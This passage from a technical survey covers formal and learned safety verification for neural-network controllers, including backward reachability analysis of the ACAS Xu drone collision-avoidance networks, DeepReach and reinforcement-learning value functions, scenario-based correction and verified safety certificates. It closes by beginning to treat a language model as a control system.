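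A controller's memory is also part of the system's state. Two runs can have the same cart positions and speeds but different hidden states, and then the controller may act differently. Zhang and Xu assume that the hidden state starts at zero, although they say the method extends to other starting values. Their backward set therefore applies to a controller that is just starting up. A controller in the middle of a run has a different hidden state, so it may crash from positions and speeds that the set leaves out.

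## The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft to advise the drone to turn or carry on. Engineers proposed running an early version on 45 small neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) searched backward from every possible collision and found that these networks could steer a drone into the path of an aircraft that would otherwise have missed it.

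### From a table to 45 networks

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance between the two, the intruder's bearing, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system has five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right.

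The designers used dynamic programming to choose among the advisories. This is a backward recursion over a grid, like the one that produces a value function. It gives every advisory a score at every grid point, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. But the recursion averages over what the intruder is likely to do instead of assuming the worst, and it also penalizes disruptive alerts, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other.

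The raw table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). Dropping grid points where the scores varied smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but this still left 120 million points with five scores each, or over 2 gigabytes. That was far too large for older avionics, which would need something below about 120 megabytes, and certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

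Julian and his co-authors trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table's scores. The best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. With an ordinary training loss, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A loss that penalised order-changing errors more heavily raised this to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, probably because it smoothed over artefacts of the grid.

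A single network took longer to run than looking up a value in the table, so the designers replaced it with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. All 45 fit in less than 3 megabytes.

### What a single network call can show

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their verifier on the 45 networks, because even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't rule out a bad advisory somewhere in a continuous range of inputs. They checked ten properties. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and it held for all 42 networks they tried. Another check found an input where a network's output contradicted the table. Checking one property took about 110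 hours of computing for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Verifiers have improved so much that *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 such problems.

All these properties concern one call to one network. Suppose a drone is flying at 200 ft/s and an intruder is 5,000 ft directly ahead, closing at 800 ft/s. A network that advises a strong turn satisfies the property above, even though the turn moves the drone only about 200 ft sideways in the roughly six seconds before the aircraft meet. In aviation, a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. A network could also alternate between advising left and right turns every second, and each advisory would pass the check while the drone flew almost straight.

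### Backward from every collision

Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the ownship keeps its speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and that the sensors are perfect. Their failure set contains every state in which the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and have no vertical separation. They asked whether the aircraft could reach any of these states from outside the system's operating range of 60,760 ft, or ten nautical miles. Unlike the two-aircraft game, in which both sides played as well as they could, this analysis assumes that the installed policy determines every turn and the intruder doesn't react.

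The search has five steps:

1. Cover the failure set with cells. Only the relative arrangement matters, so the intruder can be at the origin, flying east. The first run used cells 500 ft wide, with speed ranges of 100 ft/s and heading ranges of 1.5 degrees. There are also five possible last advisories and two vertical cases: either the aircraft stay at the same altitude or they are closing vertically. This makes 1,267,200 cells.
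2. Run the aircraft backward for one second. Each cell comes with the advisory that the ownship was following, so its turn rate is known. If the state $s$ lists positions and velocity components instead of speeds and headings, the motion at a fixed turn rate is linear, $\dot s = As$, and the state one second earlier is $e^{-A}s$. Applying this matrix to a whole polytope gives its predecessors exactly.
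3. Round the predecessors. The system now has an extra layer that rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it. All states in one grid cell then get the same advisory, and one ordinary run of the network shows which.
4. Keep only the grid cells whose advisory matches the one from step 2. The previous advisory determines which network runs, so this check has to cover all five possibilities.
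5. Repeat from what is left. A branch ends when it has no predecessors. If a matching cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, the search has found a path from outside the range to a collision.

The third step, called state quantisation, replaces the splitting and relaxing that the methods in the last two sections needed. It doesn't require looking inside the network, so the network's size and type don't matter. The rounding affects only the network's inputs, and the aircraft still move continuously.

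The number of grid cells, however, grows exponentially with the number of rounded quantities. There are only five here: two for relative position, one for heading and two for speed. The sets still spread out as the search goes back. If a cell covers a range of 100 ft/s in one aircraft's speed, the range of possible positions grows by 100 ft with each second. When every grid cell in a predecessor set has the matching advisory, the search carries the whole set back. Otherwise it splits the set and follows only the matching parts.

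### Why the search is sound, and what "complete" means

Suppose the rounded system has a path from outside the operating range to a collision. The last state on that path lies in one of the starting cells, because the cells cover the whole failure set. The state one second earlier lies in the predecessor set, because the backward step includes every possible predecessor. The network's advisory at that earlier state is the one the ownship then followed, so the search keeps the state's grid cell. The same holds for each earlier second until the path leaves the operating range, where the search would have reported it. If the search finishes without reporting anything, there is no such path. This result has no time limit, unlike the five-step sets in the previous section. In theory, a branch could go back forever without leaving the range, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

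A path to a collision in the rounded system may be an artefact of the rounding, so Bak and Tran take a starting state from the path and simulate the encounter with the original networks. If the aircraft collide, the failure is real. Otherwise, Bak and Tran halve the cell sizes, one quantity at a time, and repeat the search.

Bak and Tran prove that this process must eventually either find a real collision or prove the rounded system safe. Suppose every starting state in a small ball receives the same advisories from the original networks and leads to a collision. Each second of flight is an invertible linear map, so the ball reaches the failure set as an ellipsoid with nonzero volume. Once the cells are small enough, one of them fits inside the ellipsoid, and tracing it back leads to the ball. If a collision happens only from one exact starting state, there is no such ball, and the proof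 relies on the finite precision of computer numbers. Reaching that precision could take an impractical amount of refinement.

Only one of the two outcomes establishes whether the original networks are safe. If the search stops because the rounded system is safe at the current cell size, the original networks may still allow a collision that the rounding prevents.

### Four collisions

The first search covered speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the aircraft running the system and up to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder, the ranges used to train the networks. It usually found a real collision in under a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors.

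In one encounter, the ownship was flying at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft still came within 310 ft of each other less than a minute later. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks, or adding a "do not turn" advisory.

The second encounter is worse because the system caused the collision. The ownship, flying at 114 ft/s, was already moving clear of the path of an intruder that was catching up at 1,100 ft/s. On their starting courses, the aircraft would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart. After seven seconds of "clear of conflict", the network began a right turn that brought the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 ft of each other. Designers often judge these systems by comparing the number of collisions with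 and without the system over many simulated encounters, so a system that causes some collisions can still do well.

A third collision took 159 seconds to develop, with the ownship at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 390 ft/s. Late in the encounter, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause. The robot controller in the previous section had a similar fault, but there the jump was in the network's output.

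This third case may matter most in practice, because the intruders in the first two were faster than the ACAS Xu standard covers, although still within the range the prototype was trained for. The standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 ft/s, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

Bak and Tran found the fourth collision while looking for conditions in which the system is safe. Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With cells 250 ft wide and speed ranges of 50 ft/s, the search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. Between 950 and 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and refining the cells led to a real collision at 964 ft/s, after the aircraft had been closing vertically for 75 seconds.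 The collision was marginal, since the aircraft were 498.5 ft apart when vertical separation ran out, just inside the 500 ft limit.

### How much the proof covers

An intruder can fly straight, and a drone can follow its advisories perfectly, so a collision under those assumptions is evidence against the networks. A proof of safety that holds only under those assumptions is much weaker, because it doesn't cover an intruder that turns, a delayed response or an error in the measured position.

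The speeds are also a problem, because most of the range from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s lies above the standard's 600-knot limit, and few drones fly near that fast. Bak and Tran proved one result at more ordinary speeds, with the ownship fixed at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s. The proof took 61 seconds, or about two processor-hours at most. An earlier forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simpler open-source system with smaller networks, took 227 processor-hours at the same speeds. However, the forward method can allow for sensor error and pilot delay, which may justify the extra computation.

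Both of Bak and Tran's proofs check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,000 ft/s each can cross the 1,000 ft width of the failure set in half a second, so they can pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

The proofs apply to the rounded system, so an engineer relying on one would have to install the rounding layer on the aircraft as well. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, since the controller would then behave like a large lookup table, usually with only a small loss of performance.

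### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also tested the original networks with random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. For each vertical case, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the same number per batch as in the earlier safety tests. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch had 17 collisions on average. Collisions were rarer when the aircraft were closing vertically, because they required the right timing as well as the right course. The average was 0.07 per batch, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none.

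The collisions that did turn up were concentrated at a narrow range of speeds. At the same altitude, the ownship's average speed was 133 ft/s and the intruder's was 998. The backward search found failures far outside that range:

| Most extreme speed in a collision | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, closing vertically | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |
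| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |

Random testing showed that the networks were unsafe, and at equal altitudes a single batch would have been enough to show it. But a tester with only the simulations might reasonably have concluded that intruders below 900 ft/s were no danger. The backward search was needed to find the rarer failures and to prove anything about the cases without failures.

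These rates don't estimate real risk, because Bak and Tran sampled speeds and courses uniformly from the whole range. In the designers' simulations, which used realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000. The designers couldn't tell from those simulations whether the noise or the network caused the near collisions. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, so noise can't have caused the collisions they found.

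### A single-call property that does prove safety

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid rounding by returning to single-call properties, but with a much better choice of property. They begin with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state. This requires an existing proof that a system that starts in a certain collision-free set and takes only allowed actions never leaves that set. The verifier then has to show only that the network chooses an allowed action everywhere in the set. If it does, the system stays in the set for an unlimited time.

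Teuber and colleagues applied this to a different group of networks, which advise pilots to climb or descend. An envelope already existed for that problem. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each network has 270 ReLUs. They tested eight networks on intruders in level flight. The two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one example, the network reversed earlier advice to climb, and the aircraft had a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

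For each unsafe network, the method then listed all the regions of states where the network breaks the rule. Each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 of these regions, and finding them took 3.5 to 5.5 hours. An engineer could use the list to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

The two safe results don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and Teuber and colleagues found failures in both networks once the intruder could climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues also object that methods based on quantisation analyse only a surrogate for the real system. That objection holds if the aircraft runs the original network, but not if it also runs the rounding layer. Their method needs a proven envelope for each new problem, while Bak and Tran's needs only a model of the motion and a failure set.

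### ACAS Xu today

The 45 networks are still a research benchmark. The current standard is RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), and EUROCAE's *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020) is the European counterpart of its algorithm volume. The standardised system chooses advisories using scores computed by dynamic programming, as in the original table. It is expected to be used on drones that weigh more than 55 pounds and fly above 400 ft, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). The US Federal Aviation Administration is still developing certification standards for uncrewed aircraft of that size, according to Flying's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X*.

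Storage is also still a problem. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the tables need at least 4 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes. Their "Safety Net" combines neural networks with a small table of every grid point where a network gives the wrong advisory. At run time, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and checks the small table first. For HorizontalCAS, the networks were right at 99.65% of the grid points, and the whole system used less than 5 megabytes.

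This guarantees that the system agrees with the original table at every grid point, but not that the aircraft stay apart, because the table may be wrong. Teuber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. HorizontalCAS is much smaller than the real system. It fixes both aircraft at 200 ft/s and has about 54,000 grid points per network, whereas Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range of conditions in the standard would need about 1.2 billion.

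## Learned approximations of the unsafe set

A grid over ten state variables needs $10^{20}$ values, while a neural network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has only about half a million weights. Such a network can replace the grid if its output is close to the value function $V$ at each state. Researchers have trained networks to do this for systems with dozens of state variables, and for robots that sense their surroundings only through cameras. But nobody knows in advance where the network's output will be wrong, so a learned set can't be assumed to be an outer set or an inner set until somebody corrects or verifies it.

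### Fitting the equation at sampled points

Training a network usually requires correct answers to copy, and here the correct answers are exactly what is missing. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use the Hamilton–Jacobi equation instead. The true value function makes the left side of that equation zero at every state and time, so the training loss penalises the network $V_\theta$ wherever its left side isn't zero:

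$$\big|V_\theta(x,0)-\ell(x)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\Big|\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V_\theta}{\partial t}+H(x,\nabla V_\theta),\ \ \ell(x)-V_\theta(x,t)\Big\}\Big|.$$

The left-hand term uses samples at the final time, $t=0$, where the correct value is $\ell$. Without it, training could produce a useless solution, such as a network that outputs −1,000 everywhere. That network satisfies the equation exactly as long as $\ell$ never goes below −1,000, because a constant has no slope in time or space. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

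The loss contains the slopes of the network as well as its output. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope jumps from one piece to the next. Bansal and Tomlin use sine activations instead. On the two-aircraft game, networks with ReLU and other common activations had errors about ten times larger than those with sine activations.

Training begins at the final time and works backward. For the two-aircraft game, the first 10,000 rounds used only the final values, and the next 100,000 used sampled times that reached gradually further back. Training took 16 hours on one graphics card, for a problem that Weekly and Bayen's grid solver finishes in milliseconds.

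The advantage appears as the number of variables grows. Bansal and Tomlin rewrote the same game with three variables for each aircraft, six in all, and training took 17 hours and reached almost the same accuracy. They conclude that the computation needed depends on how complicated the value function is rather than on the number of variables. This is an easy test, though, because the six-variable function is the three-variable function in different coordinates.

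A more convincing case has one pursuer and two evaders, described by nine variables. After 20 hours of training, the network identified positions from which the pursuer can force the evaders to hit each other. Analysing the vehicles two at a time misses these positions, since each evader has an escape that works only if the other evader isn't in the way. The largest system in the paper has ten variables and describes two cars passing a stranded car on a narrow road.

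### Choosing where to sample

DeepReach draws its training states uniformly at random. With 40 variables, almost none of those states help the network learn the boundary of the unsafe set. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu keep nearly the same loss but change the sampling. Their method, Steer2Reach, simulates the system forward from random states. At each moment it applies the control and disturbance that the current network rates best for each side, plus a little random noise. The states along these paths become the training samples, and the paths change as the network improves.

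Steer2Reach also builds two known facts into the network by writing

$$V_\theta(x,t) = \ell(x) - \tau\,\rho\big(\phi_\theta(x,t)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the time remaining, $\phi_\theta$ is an ordinary network and $\rho$ is a function that is never negative, such as squaring. The value then equals $\ell$ when no time is left and can never exceed $\ell$, whatever the weights are.

Park and Tu compared it with uniform sampling and with a later version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated plans. For each method, the table gives the overlap between the learned safe set and the states that the learned controller actually keeps safe, as a share of their union, so 1 is a perfect match.

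| Problem | State variables | Uniform sampling | DeepReach with plans | Steer2Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Two-aircraft game | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Racing car | 7 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Publisher–subscriber | 40 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The clear failure is the racing car, whose equations divide by the speed and its square. Small numerical errors therefore throw the simulated paths far off course, and the network trains on states the real car would never visit. The learned controller kept the car safe from 72% of starts, compared with 82% for DeepReach with plans, which took three times as long to train.

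The 40-variable result comes from the publisher–subscriber problem, an artificial benchmark that can have any number of variables. Park and Tu took it up to 500. The error could be measured only because the benchmark has a known exact answer, which a real system of that size is unlikely to have. In games with a disturbance, the simulations also used the disturbance that the network rated as worst, so a better opponent might win from states that these tests counted as safe.

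### Learning from trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller from the results of its own actions, so it needs a simulator but no equations for the dynamics. It starts from the grid method's discrete recursion with the horizon removed: $V(x) = \min\{\ell(x), \max_u V(f(x,u))\}$. Repeating this update doesn't reliably lead to the right answer, because the equation has many solutions, including a very low constant, as with DeepReach.

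As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step. Every update now shrinks the largest difference between two guesses by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so all guesses converge to the same solution. A network called a critic estimates $Q_\theta(x,u)$, the value of taking action $u$ in state $x$. For each recorded step from $x$ to $x'$, the loss is

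$$\Big(Q_\theta(x,u) - (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) - \gamma\min\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u'}Q_\theta(x',u')\big\}\Big)^2.$$

When the actions are continuous, a second network, the actor, approximates the best $u'$.

Discounting can make unsafe states count as safe. Suppose a vehicle is 10 m from an obstacle and, whatever it does, will be 1 m inside the obstacle at the next step and stay there. Its true value is −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted value is $0.1 \cdot 10 - 0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.1$, so it counts as safe one step before a certain crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is −0.89, which is correctly negative. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the discounted safe set always contains the true one, so any extra states are unsafe. Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 removes the error but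 slows the convergence that discounting was meant to provide. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted update that preserves the boundary $V=0$.

Adversarial training handles disturbances by adding an opponent. One example is ISAACS (iterative soft adversarial actor-critic for safety), by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac. The loss keeps its form, but the maximum over actions becomes $\max_u \min_w$, as in the two-aircraft game. One actor is trained to choose actions that raise the critic's estimate, and another is trained to choose disturbances that lower it.

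If the opponent is poorly trained, the controller will look safer than it is. Training can also cycle instead of converging, because each actor keeps adapting to an earlier version of the other. *MAGICS* (2024) accounts for how the critic and both actors influence one another, and proves that its training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. Reaching an equilibrium between networks does not prove that the learned disturbance is the worst one.

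*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) combines the two approaches. The best emergency action is often an extreme one, such as full braking or a full turn, so the method compares the network's values after different actions and trains each actor to copy the better action. It therefore doesn't need the network's gradients, and the actors no longer keep adjusting to each other. Feng tested it on problems with up to 80 dimensions and on a racing task whose input is an observation of more than 16,000 numbers.

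### Why a small error can still be unsafe

On the two-aircraft game, DeepReach's mean squared error against a grid solution was about 0.0001. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.01, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. The network still put 0.43% of the states on the wrong side of the boundary.

A network can have a low training error and still rate some unsafe states as safe, as the braking car from earlier sections shows. With $\tau$ seconds left and the car still moving, the true value under full braking is $d - v\tau + 2.5\tau^2$. Suppose a network has learned this function plus $0.1\tau$. It matches $\ell$ exactly at the final time. While the car is moving, the left side of the equation is −0.1 instead of zero, so the squared error is only 0.01. But the error in the value grows with $\tau$. With four seconds left, the value is 0.4 m too high, so at 20 m/s the network rates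 a car 39.7 m from the wall as safe when it needs 40 m to stop.

A real network's errors vary across states, so the average error doesn't show how large the worst errors are. A safety filter is especially vulnerable to errors because it uses the network at the boundary of the unsafe set, where even a small error can change whether a state is classified as safe.

Yang and colleagues found a case of this in a value function that other researchers had trained for a robot dog and used on the real robot. From one starting state that leads to a collision, the network's value was in the safe range at first and entered the unsafe range only later in the run. A filter that relied on the first value would have let the dog continue toward the collision.

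### Correcting the boundary with samples

An engineer can repair this by keeping the network but moving the boundary, so that a state counts as safe only if $V_\theta$ is above some threshold $\delta$ rather than above 0. The engineer then has to determine how high $\delta$ must be.

The simplest procedure is to draw $N$ random starting states, simulate each under the learned controller, and set $\delta$ to the highest value that the network gave to any start that failed. Some failing starts may still have values above $\delta$, but they are probably rare. To bound their probability, let $q$ be the level for which a random start has probability $\varepsilon$ of both failing and having a value above $q$. The threshold ends up below $q$ only if all $N$ samples miss this group, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If $\beta$ is the acceptable risk of this happening, the engineer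 needs $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, the same condition that RF-ProVe applies to a single box. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-10}$, this gives $N = 23{,}015$. Reducing $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$ raises $N$ only to about 36,800, whereas making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller requires about ten times as many samples.

This is called scenario optimisation. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use a version that draws new samples from above the current threshold, raises the threshold if any of them fail, and stops when none in a batch fail. The bound then applies to the states in the final safe set. This matters when that set is small, because a failure rate of 0.1% over the whole domain could be 0.5% inside a safe set that makes up a fifth of it. Their formula was looser and required 75,683 samples for $\varepsilon = 0.001$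 and $\beta = 10^{-16}$.

To test the method, they undertrained a network for a car avoiding a circular obstacle, stopping after 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. At some headings the learned unsafe set was smaller than the true one. The correction expanded it past the true boundary, and only three of a million new starts from the corrected safe set failed. But the correction uses one threshold for all states, so a large error at one heading also removed safe states at headings where the network was accurate. Dividing the states into ten groups by their predicted error and correcting each group separately recovered 35% more safe volume. With a nine-variable network for three vehicles, the uncorrected safe set contained collisions, and the correction removed 26% of that set.

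Insisting on a clean batch lets a few odd failures push the threshold very high. In a later paper, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) allow $k$ failures among the $N$ samples and require

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

With $k=0$, this is the formula above. For the three vehicles, lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the domain. Conformal prediction, a widely used way of setting thresholds from held-out data, provably gives the same bound.

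The weakness of all these guarantees is that $\varepsilon$ is a probability under the distribution that produced the samples, usually a uniform one over a box of states. In nine dimensions, a smaller box with 0.1% of the volume can cover 46% of the range of every variable, and a robot could spend most of its operating time in a region like that.

Using the network in a safety filter makes the mismatch worse. The learned controller is tested from random states, but in operation it takes over from whichever state the ordinary controller has driven the robot into, typically near the boundary. The simulations also have to match reality, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

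### Proving that the learned set is safe

A formal proof covers every state, whatever the distribution. Yang and colleagues don't try to prove that the network solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which it almost certainly doesn't. They fix a backup policy $\pi$ and prove two simpler statements about every state $x$ in the domain:

$$V_\theta(x) > 0 \ \Rightarrow\ \ell(x) > 0, \qquad\qquad V_\theta(x) > 0 \ \Rightarrow\ V_\theta\big(f_\pi(x)\big) > 0.$$

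(The paper uses the opposite signs.) Together they mean that no state in the learned safe set is a failure, and that a system in the set is still in it after one step of the backup policy. A system that starts in the set and follows the backup policy therefore stays safe forever, by the same reasoning as for the control envelopes in the previous section. The learned safe set may miss some safe states, so the states outside it form an outer set of those that are unsafe under the backup policy.

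After ordinary training with the discounted loss, a gradient search finds states that break either rule, and the network trains on them. This repeats until the search finds no more. An exact solver then checks the whole domain and returns either a proof or another counterexample. If it returns a counterexample, training resumes.

The network can easily satisfy both rules by labeling every state unsafe, and in early experiments the safe set sometimes shrank to nothing. Yang and colleagues counter this by looking for harmless states just outside the safe set that enter it in one step, and training the network to include them.

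The method succeeded on all nine tasks, which have two to six state variables. The networks have only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to keep the exact solver fast enough. The proven set contained 96% of the truly safe states for a pendulum but only 40% for a six-variable robot arm, where training and verification took 14 minutes.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) improves the search for mistakes. A gradient search finds isolated points, so the network can fix one point and leave its neighbours wrong. The paper's method instead uses decision trees to find whole boxes of suspicious states, much as RF-ProVe does. States wrongly included in a box do no harm here, because the method checks each sampled state before training on it and the exact solver still makes the final check.

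The table compares the two methods. "Share" is the proportion of truly safe states that the proven set contains. Each figure is an average over three runs, and results often varied widely between runs.

| Task | State variables | Yang and colleagues: share, time | Clement and colleagues: share, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97%, 4 min | 97%, 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94%, 97 min | 95%, 21 min |
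| Racing car | 4 | no proof in 150 min | 62%, 29 min |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 46%, 139 min | 45%, 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49%, 133 min | 70%, 29 min |

Clement and colleagues tuned both methods for the largest possible coverage, which may be why the older one took much longer than in its own paper. On the cart and pole, the newer method was faster but covered no more, because boxes fit the curved edges of that system's safe set badly.

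### The racing-car trial

Clement and colleagues then used the racing-car result as a safety filter on a one-tenth-scale car. The four state variables are the car's sideways distance from its path, its heading error, and the free room on its left and right. At each step the filter predicts the next state and accepts the planned steering if that state is in the proven set. Otherwise, the backup policy steers towards the middle of the free corridor. If the predicted state is already outside the set, the car brakes.

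In a simulator with randomly placed obstacles, a steering delay and sensor errors, the car crashed in all five runs with the ordinary controller and in four with the backup policy alone. With the filter, it did not crash, and the filter intervened 58% of the time on average. The same network then steered the physical car around six obstacles on a previously unseen track.

The backup policy crashed four times, although the proof rules out crashes from inside the proven set. Either those runs left the set at some point, or the model did not match the car. For example, the model treats the free room on each side as constant, but the room changes whenever an obstacle comes up. The proof also doesn't cover braking, so the clean runs are evidence for the whole system of filter, planner and brakes. That evidence is weak, because by the formula for clean samples, five successes are compatible at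 95% confidence with a crash rate as high as 45%.

The exact solver can only handle functions made of linear pieces, so for most nonlinear tasks both papers replace the real dynamics with a ReLU network trained on simulated steps. This limits the proof more generally, because the theorem assumes that the network is exactly right throughout the proven set. Clement and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by proving that the predicted next value exceeds $Le$, where $e$ bounds the model's prediction error and $L$ bounds how much $V_\theta$ changes per unit of distance. This still requires a guaranteed bound on the error, which a test set alone can't supply.

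### Filters that learn from images

In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy proposed latent safety filters for failures that a distance formula can't describe, such as a robot arm spilling a drink. An encoder network turns camera images into a vector called a latent state, and a learned world model predicts how the latent state will change after each action. The failure set is also learned, and safety training then runs on latent states instead of physical ones.

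Such a filter enforces one fixed definition of failure. Tabbara and colleagues add the rule to the input, as a sentence naming the objects the robot must not disturb. The encoder from π0.5, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, combines the camera views, the joint positions and the sentence into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The same scene can therefore have different values under different rules. If the critic rejects an action, the filter samples alternatives and uses the one closest to the original that the critic accepts. In simulated pick-and-place, wiping and stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations, and some of this improvement carried over to rules it had not been trained on.

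The training images still need labels that mark which ones show a failure. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision–language models, which answer questions about pictures, as a source of these labels. A yes-or-no answer gives $\ell$ only two values, such as 1 and −1, so the filter loses the information about distance from failure that a margin usually provides.

With two-valued labels, discounting also makes the filter count a state as safe when failure is unavoidable but far enough away. If the failure is $k$ steps away, the discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive for every failure seven or more steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 69 steps. A higher acceptance margin raises the limit, but the filter still misses unavoidable failures beyond it.

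Each learned part adds an assumption that the grid method didn't need:

| Learned part | What has to be true | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | situations with the same latent state are equally safe | the camera can't show that a closed jug is full |
| World model | its predictions hold for every action the filter considers | the arm pushes harder than in any training run |
| Failure labels | every real failure gets the label "failure" | the arm hides a spill from the camera |
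| Value function | no doomed state gets a value above the margin | the training data contain few near misses |
| Safety policy | it finds the escape that the value function promises | the only escape is a movement it rarely tried |

These errors can combine. A perfect value function doesn't help if the encoder has discarded the fact that the jug is full, and a proof about the latent states wouldn't reveal the problem.

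Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, note that earlier latent filters lack sound, calibrated guarantees, and apply conformal prediction to the world model and the failure classifier. They use the world model's errors on held-out data to build an error region around each prediction. For a plan of $T$ steps, they divide the total risk $\delta$ equally, so each step gets $\delta/T$. They also raise the failure classifier's threshold until it catches a chosen share of the held-out failures. A planner then accepts only plans whose possible latent states all stay on the safe side of that threshold and within the region that the held-out data cover.

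The guarantee requires the errors during operation to have the same distribution as the errors in the held-out data. Nath and colleagues collect those data from random runs with varied starts and goals. But a planner searches for the plan that looks best under the learned model, and a plan may look best because the model is wrong about it.

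## What the unsafe set would be for a language model

A language model also runs in a loop. It reads the text so far, picks a token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats. We can therefore define the same kind of set as for a car or an aircraft, containing every prompt that leads to an unsafe answer. Certified results so far cover much smaller problems, such as changing one word in a sentence.

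### The text as a state

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a control system whose state is the whole sequence of tokens. Unlike the car's state, which always has two numbers, this state grows at every step, when either the user or the model adds a token.

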